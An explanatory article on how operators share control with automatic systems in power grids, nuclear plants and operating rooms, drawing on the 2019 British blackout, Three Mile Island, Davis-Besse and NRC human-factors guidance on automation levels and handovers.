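# Human authority over automation in control rooms and operating rooms: cases from power grids, nuclear and process plants, and surgery

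## How people and automatic systems share control

Power grids, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and operating rooms all depend on automatic equipment that acts faster than people can, and on people who are responsible for the result. In these settings, human authority over automation is the right and the practical ability to start, change, stop or refuse an action of the system. Someone may have the right to stop a machine but lack the time, the information or a working switch to do it. The person at the controls of a plant or grid is the operator, and in an operating room the surgeon and the anaesthetist have that role.

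### Three workplaces

In a grid control centre, a few operators watch a map of the high-voltage network and keep generation equal to demand from second to second. They judge the balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which in Britain should be 50 hertz (Hz) and drops when generation falls short. The operators mostly instruct power stations, batteries and regional distribution companies that other people own and run. Generators and batteries also react to frequency automatically, and relays (switches that respond to a measured value) disconnect a damaged line in less than a tenth of a second. A grid can go from normal running to a blackout within minutes, sometimes faster.

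In a nuclear control room, a small crew led by a shift supervisor works at panels or screens that show readings from the whole plant. Refineries and chemical works have similar control rooms. According to *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), an International Atomic Energy Agency guide for designers, automatic controllers commonly hold temperature, pressure and flow at set values, and in many plants they also run start-up and shut-down. Separate equipment stops the nuclear reaction if a reading passes a safe limit. Engineers call this shutdown a scram or trip. Some faults need a response within seconds, while others build up over hours as the crew works out what the readings mean.

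In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon usually sits at a console a few metres from the patient, watches a magnified picture from a camera inside the body, and moves hand controls. The robot's arms copy these movements on a smaller scale, and its software filters out hand tremor. An assistant at the table changes the instruments. The anaesthetist works near the patient with a ventilator, monitors and pumps that deliver drugs into a vein. Some pumps calculate their own rate from a model of how the drug spreads through the body. If something fails, the team has to keep the patient alive while looking for the fault. A torn artery needs a response within seconds, and a patient who stops breathing has a few minutes at most.

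### Three layers of control

Automatic equipment in these workplaces does two separate jobs. Normal automatic control keeps the process where people want it, as a thermostat does in a house. A separate protection system acts only when a measured value passes a limit, and then it shuts down or disconnects part of the plant. Interlocks, which block a command unless set conditions hold, are a form of protection. A person supervises both control and protection as a third layer.

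According to the IAEA, operators can typically switch normal control to manual when they wish, but protection systems leave them little scope to intervene, and a scram function may leave none. Practice differs between countries and plants. Some designs let operators veto protection, and they can do so mistakenly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, operators cut back a safety system that the reactor needed.

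Engineers call the person's part supervisory control. *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, a paper by Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, compares it to an outer control loop around the inner loops that automatic equipment runs. Outer loops act less often and more slowly than inner ones. The supervisor plans, watches alarms, diagnoses problems, and checks that the automatic systems have done what they should. The supervisor also has to check that a signal is true before acting on it. Kisner and colleagues think people often overlook this duty. Crews respond to false alarms and bad data, often without verifying them.

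### One disturbance, layer by layer

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London on 9 August 2019, and every layer of control acted within two minutes. The sequence below comes from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, which then balanced Britain's grid. Times are measured from the electrical fault, and power is in megawatts (MW).

| Time after the fault | Layer | Event |
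|---|---|---|
| 0.07 s | Protection | Breakers at both ends of the line open and clear the fault |
| 0.35 s | Normal control | Turbine controllers at Hornsea wind farm react wrongly; output drops from 799 to 62 MW |
| About 1 s | Protection | A steam turbine at Little Barford power station trips (244 MW); small generators totalling about 500 MW disconnect themselves |
| About 1 s | Normal control | Batteries and generators begin to add power |
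| 25 s | Normal control | The added power halts the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz |
| 58 s | Protection | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips (210 MW) |
| 76 s | Protection | Frequency passes 48.8 Hz; relays disconnect 931 MW of demand, some 1.1 million customers |
| 85 s | Person | Staff at Little Barford trip a second gas turbine by hand, because of high steam pressure |
| 107 s | Person | The control room begins instructing generators to restore frequency |
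| 4 min 42 s | All layers | Frequency returns to 50 Hz |

The log also records calls for standby reserve from 16:53, without seconds, so the control room may have given its first order somewhat before the 107-second mark, though still after the automatic response had started. The company was describing its own performance only four weeks after the event, but the times come from several companies' records, and the consultancy DNV GL reviewed the analysis. *What happened on August 9th*, the UK Energy Research Centre's guide to the official investigations, also gives a gap of less than 80 seconds between the lightning and the disconnection of customers.

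Automatic demand disconnection, which Bialek (2019) calls the "last line of defence" against a blackout, works in pre-planned stages. On 9 August 2019, it operated in Great Britain for the first time in eleven years, according to *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021). No operator chose which homes would lose power that afternoon. People had exercised their authority earlier, when they set the relays and wrote the rule that automatic reserve must cover the largest single expected loss, which was 1,000 MW that day. The actual loss reached 1,481 MW in about a second. The IAEA objects to describing machines as having authority because, in its view, the designer has the authority and exercises it through automation.

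Some of the earlier choices turned out badly. The scheme cut off Newcastle airport, although planners intend to spare critical sites. The small generators' own protection removed power from a grid that was already short of it. Control-room staff regained clear authority only during the recovery, when distribution companies may not reconnect customers until the control room tells them to. The control room began giving those instructions at 16:58, and the last customers had power again by 17:37.

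### Degrees of automation

Automatic systems vary in how much they leave to people. The best-known scale of this has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. In the version that most later writers use, the computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a fixed time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the person always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9.

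A single rating of how automated a system is doesn't show which tasks the machine does. It may take all the measurements, for example, while people make every decision. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

When a power station fails, the task of replacing its output can be automated to different degrees. At a low degree, instruments show the falling frequency and the operator decides which station to call on. At a middle degree, software calculates the shortfall and proposes a set of stations, and the orders go out when the operator accepts. At a high degree, batteries and generators respond to the frequency directly and the operator sees the result on a screen. Machines do the measuring in every case, but the operator has less authority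 over the choice of response as automation increases. Operator approval is of little use when the response must come in one second, so in Britain the fast part of the job runs at the high degree and the slower part still goes through the control room.

Designers long assigned each task to either a person or a machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the interest in intermediate levels of automation as an attempt to keep operators involved, and so more aware of what the system is doing. It is less certain whether scales of automation levels predict how crews behave in a real plant. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of this type may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems, and experiments in nuclear control rooms have since tested this. The scales remain useful for describing who does what.

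### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the person supervising it. The paper is about process plants, with examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate what they can, and the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate, with little planned support. Broadly, the operator must monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

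Operators need practised manual skills to take over from an automatic system. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. If the process needs manual control, something has probably gone wrong with it, and controlling it then takes more skill than usual.

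Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the effect. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Knowledge of what the process is doing right now, part of what later researchers named situation awareness, is shorter-lived. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up, but someone who must take over in seconds starts without it.

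In her account, monitoring is the worse task, although it looks easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but it is unclear who would notice if the alarm system failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects until they reach the limit of what they can correct.

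Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, and then ask the person to check that it decides correctly. Nobody can do that in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designer thought inadequate for the job. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. Her last irony is that the automation that fails least often may need the most spending on training, because it gives operators the least practice.

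Bainbridge still supports automation in some cases. Where a failure runs its course within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers can't supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wants the plant to shut itself down. For other cases, she suggests a period of hands-on control in every shift or regular practice on a simulator. She acknowledges that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and she doubts that written procedures fill the gap. She sees another irony in training people to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence.

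Much of her paper is reasoning from a small set of studies, several of them on pilots. Later work mostly supports it. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* reproduces a 1995 study in which Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of automation, starting with manual work, and found the worst performance under full automation. It also cites a 2006 study in which pilots who used automation cross-checked their instruments less effectively and flew less well by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation*, states that awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively" and requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persist.

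Bainbridge and the IAEA appear to disagree about how automatic systems should fail. Bainbridge wants them to "fail obviously", because a slow decline is hard to spot. The IAEA wants them to fail gradually, so that operators don't have to take over all at once in an area where they have little practice. Both concerns are sound, and a design can meet both if the system gives up its functions one at a time and clearly announces each loss. Without those announcements, the operator gets no warning and is eventually left with little time to respond.

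### Four questions about any such system

A person's authority over a machine depends first on who may command it. A person may cancel an automatic action, and automation may cancel or block a person's order. A written right to override is of little use if the event ends before anyone can exercise it.

The person usually learns of trouble through an alarm, which signals a condition that needs a timely response. Alarms can arrive too late, arrive in such numbers that nobody can read them, or fail to arrive at all while the screens look normal.

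When automation hands control to a person as planned, the person has time to learn the state of the process. When it disengages without warning, the person takes over a process already in trouble, along with any problems the automation was masking. Handing control back to the automation also requires care, because the person must know which tasks the automation is doing and the automation must track which tasks the person is doing.

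Automatic systems also differ in the state they enter when they fail. A reactor shuts down, though its fuel still needs cooling. A robot arm may hold still, and some devices switch to a simpler fallback mode. A state that is safe for one machine can be bad for everything around it. During the British grid disturbance of 2019, about 60 trains shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and according to National Grid ESO, half of them could not restart until a technician came out to each one.

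## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators cut back a safety system that was needed

After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6 per cent of full power. At Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the reactor shut itself down within seconds of a fault on 28 March 1979, and an emergency cooling system started on its own two minutes later. The operators then cut the system's flow to less than a tenth of what it had been, and about half the core melted. Engineers have cited the accident ever since as a reason to keep people from interfering with protection systems.

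### From a failed pump to a damaged core

In a reactor of this type, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. The hot water then passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, connected to the reactor's own loop, holds water with a cushion of steam on top. Operators control the loop's pressure by heating or cooling this tank. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high.

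The feedwater pumps stopped about half a minute after 4:00 a.m. The reactor loop could not shed its heat, so its pressure rose, and the relief valve opened three seconds later, as intended. At eight seconds the protection system tripped the reactor. Pressure fell, and at about 13 seconds the valve's electrical supply switched off, which was the command to close. The valve stuck open, but a lamp on the control panel went out. Designers had wired the lamp to show the command, not the valve's actual position, so the operators thought the valve had closed.

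At two minutes, low pressure in the loop automatically started high-pressure injection, an emergency system that pumps water into the reactor. Within about another three minutes, the operators had throttled it, cutting the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute (about 3,800 litres) to less than 100, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident. Separately, backup feedwater pumps had started by then, but closed valves blocked their flow until an operator noticed at eight minutes.

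Water kept draining through the relief valve. By 5:41 the crew had switched off all four of the reactor's main coolant pumps, which were shaking because of steam in the water, and the top of the core was uncovered soon afterwards. At 6:22 they closed another valve in the same pipe, stopping a leak that had lasted two hours and 22 minutes. They still did not understand the accident, and injection remained off or too low for long periods. Steady pumped cooling returned only that evening. The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left injection running.

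### Why the water level misled them

No instrument showed how much water was in the reactor vessel, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser. This normally works, because the pressuriser level falls when the loop loses water. But when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, escaping steam lowers the pressure throughout the loop, and hot water elsewhere in the loop begins to boil. The new steam takes up far more room than the water it came from and pushes the remaining water up into the pressuriser. The level there can rise while the reactor empties, and the gauge at Three Mile Island was probably reading correctly.

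The high reading alarmed the operators because they had been trained to keep the pressuriser's water level within a set range and, above all, to avoid "going solid", which means filling it completely. Filling it would remove the steam cushion they normally used to control pressure, and a small change in temperature could then cause a damaging surge. So when the level rose while an emergency system was pouring in more water, they cut the flow, as they had practised. They should have stopped, because pressure was falling while the water temperature held steady, which indicated a leak. But they had to notice this while more than a hundred alarms were active, and they already had an explanation that fitted the gauge they trusted most.

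A crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake on 24 September 1977. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Feedwater failed, the relief valve stuck open, and for twenty minutes, he writes, the plant and its operators behaved almost exactly as those at Three Mile Island later did. Then he realised what was wrong, and the crew recovered. Derivan is defending his profession and recounting his own success, and his reactor had been running at about 9 per cent power, so it had much less heat to remove. Still, when two crews at different plants make the same mistake, their training and instruments are a likelier cause than carelessness.

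### Starting, stopping and bypassing

IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out how people and nuclear safety systems should share control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote the standard's 1991 edition into federal rules. The standard requires a protective action to run to completion, whether a person or an automatic signal started it. An operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. As a result, a momentary signal can't leave a valve half open, and equipment doesn't switch itself off when a reading drifts back across the limit.

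This rule would probably not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. "Completion" means that the equipment has done what the signal called for, such as starting the pumps and opening the valves, not that water must flow until the accident is over. The rule protects against accidental interruption, but the crew reduced injection deliberately, after it had fully started. An older standard, IEEE 279, had contained much the same requirement since 1971.

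IEEE 603 also requires a way to start each automatic protective action by hand from the control room, with as few separate operations as possible. It sets tighter limits on bypasses, which plants sometimes need in order to disable part of a safety system for testing, maintenance or start-up. The control room must continuously show when part of the system has been taken out of service. An interlock must also block bypasses used in normal operation, such as during start-up, when plant conditions don't allow them.

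### Time to think before acting

Other design rules aim to spare operators from having to act in the first minutes of an accident. Under the German 30-minute rule, automatic systems must be able to control a design-basis accident (one the designers had to plan for) for 30 minutes without needing the crew to act. Lackman and Söderlund (2013), in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, find the same 30-minute period in IAEA guidance and write that it is meant to keep operators from jumping to conclusions and intervening wrongly. During that time, operators should still be able to follow what the automatic systems are doing and what effect they have.

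The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets out in more detail when a designer may count on an operator's action in a safety analysis. The designer has to allow the crew time to diagnose the event and then time to carry out the action, and both depend on the kind of event and the action required. If the function is needed sooner than that, it has to be automatic.

Both approaches restrict designers, but a crew may still act in the first half hour, as the crew at Three Mile Island did within five minutes. Some plants go further and physically block the action. At a Swedish nuclear plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited, operators could not intervene in most safety functions. They could partly intervene in the closing of the valves that isolate the reactor, but only when sensor readings met certain conditions. Lackman and Söderlund report a general tendency since Three Mile Island and Chernobyl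 to automate more and to give operators fewer ways to stop automatic safety functions.

### Who may act, and who may break the licence

US law also allows only licensed operators and senior operators to work a reactor's controls, with a limited exception for trainees, under Section 50.54 of Title 10 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The regulations define "controls" as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is roughly the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or slow down. Anyone who works other equipment that may affect power or reactivity needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the plant is running, and further staffing rules require a senior operator in the control room too.

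A plant's licence comes with technical specifications, the approved limits within which the plant must run. An unforeseen emergency could require a crew to go outside them. Chilk (1982), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the NRC's 5–0 vote in July 1982 to publish a proposed rule for such cases. The resulting rule, now paragraphs (x) and (y) of section 50.54, allows a reasonable departure from the licence in an emergency on two conditions. The departure must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

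A licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, an NRC notice clarifying the rule, explains that no one of lower rank may approve it. The supervisor on a night shift can therefore decide without waiting for a manager or the regulator. Even with approval, an interlock or a locked door elsewhere in the plant can still prevent the crew from acting.

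The same power appears in Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new commercial reactors that dates from 30 March 2026, according to the eCFR (2026). The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* also let a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve a departure at plants that don't rely on their operators to control an accident. They also cover reactors that vary their output to follow demand. At these reactors, a licensed person, an automatic controller or a protection system with cautious settings must be able to refuse a demand immediately if it could threaten safe operation. Any one of the three is enough, so a plant can leave the refusal entirely to a machine.

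### Operators who supplied what automation did not

For the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, Lackman and Söderlund collected evidence against locking operators out of safety systems, a policy that would look sensible if Three Mile Island were the only evidence. They argue that incident reports give a biased picture because investigators write them when something has gone wrong. When an operator notices a problem and fixes it early, there is usually no incident to report.

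One of the two events they describe in detail occurred at Vandellòs 1 in Spain on 19 October 1989. A turbine failure started a fire that melted the compressed-air pipes and destroyed cables, while seawater flooded the reactor building. Most of the valves ran on compressed air, but each also had a handwheel, so the crew adjusted valves by hand. They also kept the two remaining circulation fans running. The reactor's carbon dioxide coolant came within 0.4 bar and 5°C of the values at which the plant could have lost its cooling. The crew had restored heat removal by the next day.

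At Forsmark 1 in Sweden, on 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside the plant sent a surge through its electrical system and disabled several backup power units. Two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to supply power automatically. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but the operators lost many of their readings, including the positions of the control rods, and could not be sure that the shutdown had worked. After 22 minutes they connected the two generators by hand, which restored their instruments. The later investigation concluded that a meltdown would have been likely if all four power trains had failed and nobody had intervened within eight hours. The operators' action was important, but only two trains had failed, so that conclusion describes a more serious event than the one they faced.

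Lackman and Söderlund describe two events chosen because the operators did well, so their cases can't show how often operators help or harm. They say they found it very difficult to get records of early saves, although experienced staff told them many such stories. They propose observing crews at work instead of relying on incident files. Their cases still show that automation can lose its power, air or sensors, and that people then need equipment they can operate by hand.

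Both crews started or replaced functions that automation had failed to provide, and neither stopped a working safety system. The two cases therefore strongly support manual controls, but they provide little evidence about whether operators should be able to turn emergency cooling down, as those at Three Mile Island did.

### Davis-Besse, 1985: the same crew disabled and restored the water

The 1985 loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse, a plant of the same make as Three Mile Island, bears on both questions. NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) gives a timed account based on computer records and interviews with the crew. One of the two main feedwater pumps stopped at 1:35 a.m. on 9 June, with the plant at 90 per cent power, and the reactor tripped 30 seconds later. Valves in the steam lines then closed when they should not have, which cut off steam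 to the other pump. In plants of this design, the steam generators can boil dry in as little as five minutes.

Auxiliary feedwater would start automatically once the water level fell far enough. An operator had been trained to start by hand anything he expected to start automatically, so he got permission to start the feedwater himself. He went to a panel at the back of the room and pressed the wrong two buttons. They signalled that both steam generators had a broken or leaking steam line, so the system shut off auxiliary feedwater to both.

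One channel of the automatic system had detected the low level four seconds before he pressed the buttons, and the other detected it five seconds after, so acting early gained almost nothing. The design gave his mistaken command higher priority, so it replaced the correct one. The layout of the panel made the slip easy. He had to work out which signal would indirectly start the pumps, then find its buttons among five identical sets at knee height, while alarms sounded and colleagues called out information. The NRC team pointed out that the panel could have had a single button labelled for starting auxiliary feedwater.

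The shift supervisor corrected the error about a minute later. According to the NRC, the error would have had no significant effect on safety if the equipment had then worked. But two valves failed to reopen, and both auxiliary pumps had tripped because their turbines ran too fast. By 1:44 the crew had tried everything they could from the control room.

Equipment operators ran to locked rooms deep in the plant. They had no reactor operator's licence, but the valves and pumps they were going to operate were not legally "controls". Two of them opened the jammed valves in about three and a half minutes. The two who went to restart the pumps had never done that job before, and they thought they had opened steam valves that were still shut. A more experienced colleague arrived and opened them with a valve wrench.

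The assistant shift supervisor meanwhile went to prepare an electric start-up pump, which didn't need steam. Until January that year, operators could start it with one switch in the control room. The plant had since isolated it because a break in its pipes could have damaged the auxiliary pumps in the same rooms. He opened four valves and put fuses back in the pump's electrical supply in about four minutes. Other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes when they walked through the procedure. Water reached one steam generator at 1:51:30, after nearly 12 minutes with no feedwater from any source.

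The crew also repeated part of the error made at Three Mile Island. The relief valve on the pressuriser stuck open at 1:51, and the panel showed that it had received a signal to close. After the 1979 accident, the plant had installed an acoustic monitor so that operators could tell whether the valve was actually shut. The operator checked the pressuriser level instead of the monitor, saw that the level was steady and wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. As a precaution, he then shut the block valve in the same line, about 24 seconds after the relief valve had opened, which protected the plant from his mistake.

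Once the auxiliary pumps were running, they supplied too much water. The average temperature of the reactor coolant fell from 592°F to 540°F (311°C to 282°C) in about six minutes, and its pressure also dropped. The operators cut the flow and later stopped it. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, they were cutting back a safety system, but this time they were right to do so. If operators had never been allowed to override automatic protection, the steam generators would have kept overfilling and the reactor would have kept cooling too fast.

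The better lesson from 1979 is therefore a narrower one, that people should be able to start protection easily and do its job by hand when it fails. They also need to be able to reduce it, but only when readings that bear directly on the danger show that the plant no longer needs it. Emergency procedures written after Three Mile Island base that decision on the subcooling margin, which is how far the reactor's water is below its boiling point at the current pressure. That margin was gone while the operators in 1979 were worrying about a full pressuriser, whereas at Davis-Besse it remained adequate throughout.

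### Treating symptoms before finding the cause

Before 1979, emergency procedures at US plants were mostly event-based. Each one covered a particular accident, such as a broken pipe, so the crew had to diagnose the accident before they could choose the right procedure. The operators at Three Mile Island misdiagnosed the accident, so they did not follow the procedure for a leak.

Manufacturers and plant owners then moved to symptom-based procedures. Under these, the crew watches a few vital functions, above all core cooling, and restores any that are failing, even if nobody knows the cause. Kisner and colleagues, who examined one plant's newly revised procedures, compare this to a doctor who stabilises an emergency patient before making a diagnosis. The immediate aim is to reach a temporary safe, steady state so that the crew has time to investigate. Like Bainbridge, Kisner and colleagues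 don't expect written procedures to cover every unforeseen fault.

Davis-Besse had procedures of the new kind in 1985, in a loose-leaf book with tabs. The assistant shift supervisor read the steps aloud while the operators answered. He reached the check for feedwater and found there was none, which meant he had to turn to a section called "Lack of Heat Transfer". He didn't need to know why the water had stopped. He opened the book at that tab, then left it on the desk and went to find out why the pumps had failed.

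If both steam generators boiled dry, the procedure required the crew to use feed-and-bleed cooling as a last resort, pumping water into the reactor loop and letting hot, radioactive water out into the containment building. The instruments made it hard to tell when both generators were dry. A generator counted as dry if its level fell below 8 inches, on a gauge that ran from 0 to 250, or if its pressure fell below a set value and kept falling. No trend recorder tracked the pressure, and a computer display meant to provide this information was out of service.

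Plant records show that both steam generators met the definition at 1:48:51. The operators didn't know this, but one of them recommended feed-and-bleed when he saw the reactor water reach 591°F. The shift supervisor knew feed-and-bleed would mean days of shutdown and cleanup, and he waited for his colleagues in the pump rooms. He later told investigators that he trusted the method from simulator training and would have used it if necessary. The start-up pump delivered water two minutes and 39 seconds after the procedure's limit passed.

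## Digital nuclear control rooms: handing tasks between automation and crew

Operators in older nuclear control rooms read dials and turn switches on long panels. In a digital control room they sit at screens, and software can take over work that crews used to do, including steps of their written procedures. If the software fails or cannot handle a situation, the crew has to take that work back. Designers decide which tasks to automate years before anyone runs the plant, and since the accident at Three Mile Island the NRC has reviewed how they decide.

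### From the plant's goals to the crew's tasks

Reviewers use the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012), which is guidance and has no legal force of its own. Human factors engineering means fitting equipment and tasks to the people who work with them. NUREG-0711 divides the designer's work into twelve parts, from managing the programme to monitoring how well people perform once the plant is running.

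The designer has to find out what problems operators have had at similar plants, partly by interviewing them about events such as the loss of a screen, and then work down from the plant's goals to its equipment. One goal is to protect the public, which requires functions such as removing heat from the reactor. One way to remove heat is feed-and-bleed cooling, which depends on a relief valve like the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island.

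For each main function, the designer must name the readings that show when the plant needs it, whether it is available and running, whether it is achieving its purpose, and when it can stop. The crew in 1979 used the wrong reading to decide when emergency cooling could stop.

Next, the designer chooses how far to automate each function. NUREG-0711 offers five levels, shown here with an invented example in which a feedwater pump stops and a standby pump has to replace it.

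| Level | What happens when the pump stops |
|---|---|
| Manual control | The operator starts the standby pump and adjusts the flow |
| Shared operation | The operator starts the pump, and a controller adjusts the flow |
| Operation by consent | Software prepares the start and carries it out when the operator approves |
| Operation by exception | Software starts the pump unless a condition defined in advance, such as a suspected leak, calls for the operator |
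| Fully automatic | Low water level starts the pump with no step for the operator |

Automation suits tasks that need a very fast response, constant repetition or very precise control. According to the NRC, an action needed within seconds of a pump trip should probably be automatic, because operators are unlikely to notice and respond in time. Operators should handle tasks that depend on knowledge and judgement. They should also handle some tasks that a machine could do, if the work keeps them aware of the plant or prevents boredom. These reasons can conflict, since a task that needs a fast response may also be one that would keep operators informed. Cost and past practice matter too, and NUREG-0711 has no formula for weighing all these factors.

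Bainbridge complained that designers automate what they can and leave people with the remainder. NUREG-0711 partly addresses this by making the designer add up everything the crew has to do, including watching the automation, detecting its failures and taking over from it. Tasks that are reasonable alone might still interfere with each other.

The designer then breaks the crew's share into specific tasks and works out which alarms, displays and controls each one needs. Next, the designer groups the tasks into jobs and checks the workload of each job. The designer settles the details of the screens, procedures and training only after these checks.

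### Testing the whole design with crews

Designers test parts of a control room during design, for example by comparing a mouse with a touch screen. The main test comes late, when crews work through normal and emergency scenarios on a simulator of the complete design. The scenarios have to include failures of the automation and the instruments.

The crews must first train as plant staff would, until their performance stops changing from one trial to the next, but they may not rehearse the test scenarios. A separate group tries out the test beforehand. Each crew gets a similar mix of scenarios, and the order varies so that the easy one doesn't always come first. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because that controls bias only with more crews than these tests have.

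Testers record how the plant behaves, how quickly and accurately the crew works, and how much effort the work takes. They compare what operators believe about the plant with its actual state. They also measure how long operators spend working the screens, such as finding the right display. The designer must set a criterion for every measure and say in advance which criteria decide whether the design passes. If the crews miss a pass/fail criterion, the designer must resolve the problem before anyone accepts the design.

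The applicant runs this test on its own product. People other than the original analysts must check the data analysis, although they may work for the same organisation. NUREG-0711 warns that testers can give crews subtle cues and that crews may try harder because someone is watching. It also asks designers to state how the test differs from real operation, for example that a simulator crew feels no conflict between safety and production. The shift supervisor at Davis-Besse faced that conflict when he held off feed-and-bleed cooling, but a simulator crew would lose nothing by starting it promptly.

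### A procedure that waits for consent

Suppose the designer chooses operation by consent for bringing a second feedwater pump into service during start-up. A computer-based procedure reads the plant's instruments, checks that the conditions for the next step are met, and shows the operator the step it proposes. The operator checks the proposal and approves it. The software starts the pump, confirms that the flow has risen, and reports that the step is complete. The next step is to open a valve that only a person can open, so the software stops until someone has done so.

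NUREG-0700, the NRC's guide to reviewing screens and controls, covers much of how tasks pass between automation and crew. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) examine its rules one by one in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*. Under these rules, the screen should show which steps belong to the software and which to the operator. Operators should be able to ask why the software recommends an action. The software should alert them if it meets an obstacle, such as a pump that starts without producing flow, but otherwise it should require little input and avoid interrupting them.

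Such a procedure can apply rules that people find hard to apply under pressure. At Davis-Besse, it could have alerted the crew when both steam generators met the written definition of dry, provided its sensors and display worked.

Requiring consent protects the plant only if the operator checks each step before approving it. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, review research on trust and find that operators who overestimate automation's reliability tend to monitor it poorly. An operator who has approved a hundred correct steps may approve the next one without looking. Asking for approval more often could make this worse. A designer could instead ask for approval only at steps that are hard to reverse, but the software would then do more between approvals.

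### What a handover requires

In a planned handover, such as the one at the manual valve in the start-up procedure, the operator expects the change. Other handovers begin when the plant changes state, when a particular event occurs, or when a controller can no longer perform its function. In some experimental systems, a drop in the operator's performance triggers the handover.

Where automation can change its role without an order from the operator, NUREG-0700 requires a warning early enough for the operator to override the change. The display should also give the reason for the change and confirm when it has happened. The crew also needs an alert if automation doesn't start when it should. These rules are meant to keep the operator from thinking the software is still handling a task after it has stopped.

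The guide calls for "adequate time" but doesn't give a number of seconds. A crew has to notice the change, learn the state of the process, find the controls and act before the plant reaches a limit. After a loss of feedwater like the one at Davis-Besse, the crew has to do all of this before the steam generators boil dry. Time spent looking for the right screen leaves less time to act. Joe and colleagues list the extra workload of moving to manual control as a known problem of automated systems. Designers have to show in the simulator test that crews can manage this workload in the time available.

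Higgins and colleagues found a gap in the rules for overriding automated changes. NUREG-0700 says that operators should have time to override a change the system has started, but no guideline covers the control they would use to do so. A design could therefore meet the written rule by giving ample warning, but have an override button so hard to find that operators would have little practical ability to refuse the change.

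### Automation that adjusts its share of the work

The division of tasks in NUREG-0711 is fixed, whereas in adaptive automation the system changes its share while the plant is running, for instance by taking on more tasks when the crew is overloaded. Supporters hope this will keep operators in practice and aware of the plant while relieving them when they are busy. An earlier NRC review by O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The review also found signs that operators noticed failures and recovered from them better, but the research was limited.

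The system has to detect when operators need help. It might track their performance or estimate their workload from physical signs, but either method needs a threshold. If an operator's performance drifts above and below it every few seconds, the automation will take tasks and give them back just as often. Physical measures can change even faster. Holding each division of tasks for a minimum time would stop the rapid switching, but Higgins and colleagues say nobody knows how long that time should be, or how many different divisions operators can keep track of.

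Designers can define the arrangements in advance, which lets crews train for each one, or let operators define them on the spot. Defining them on the spot fits the situation better but takes effort when the crew may have none to spare. NUREG-0700 favours arrangements defined in advance. It also warns that switching can disrupt ongoing work, and that adaptive automation may disrupt performance when it takes over analysis and decisions. Adaptive automation seems to work better for gathering information and carrying out actions. A system that responds to overload by reassigning tasks therefore risks giving an already busy crew a change of roles to handle as well.

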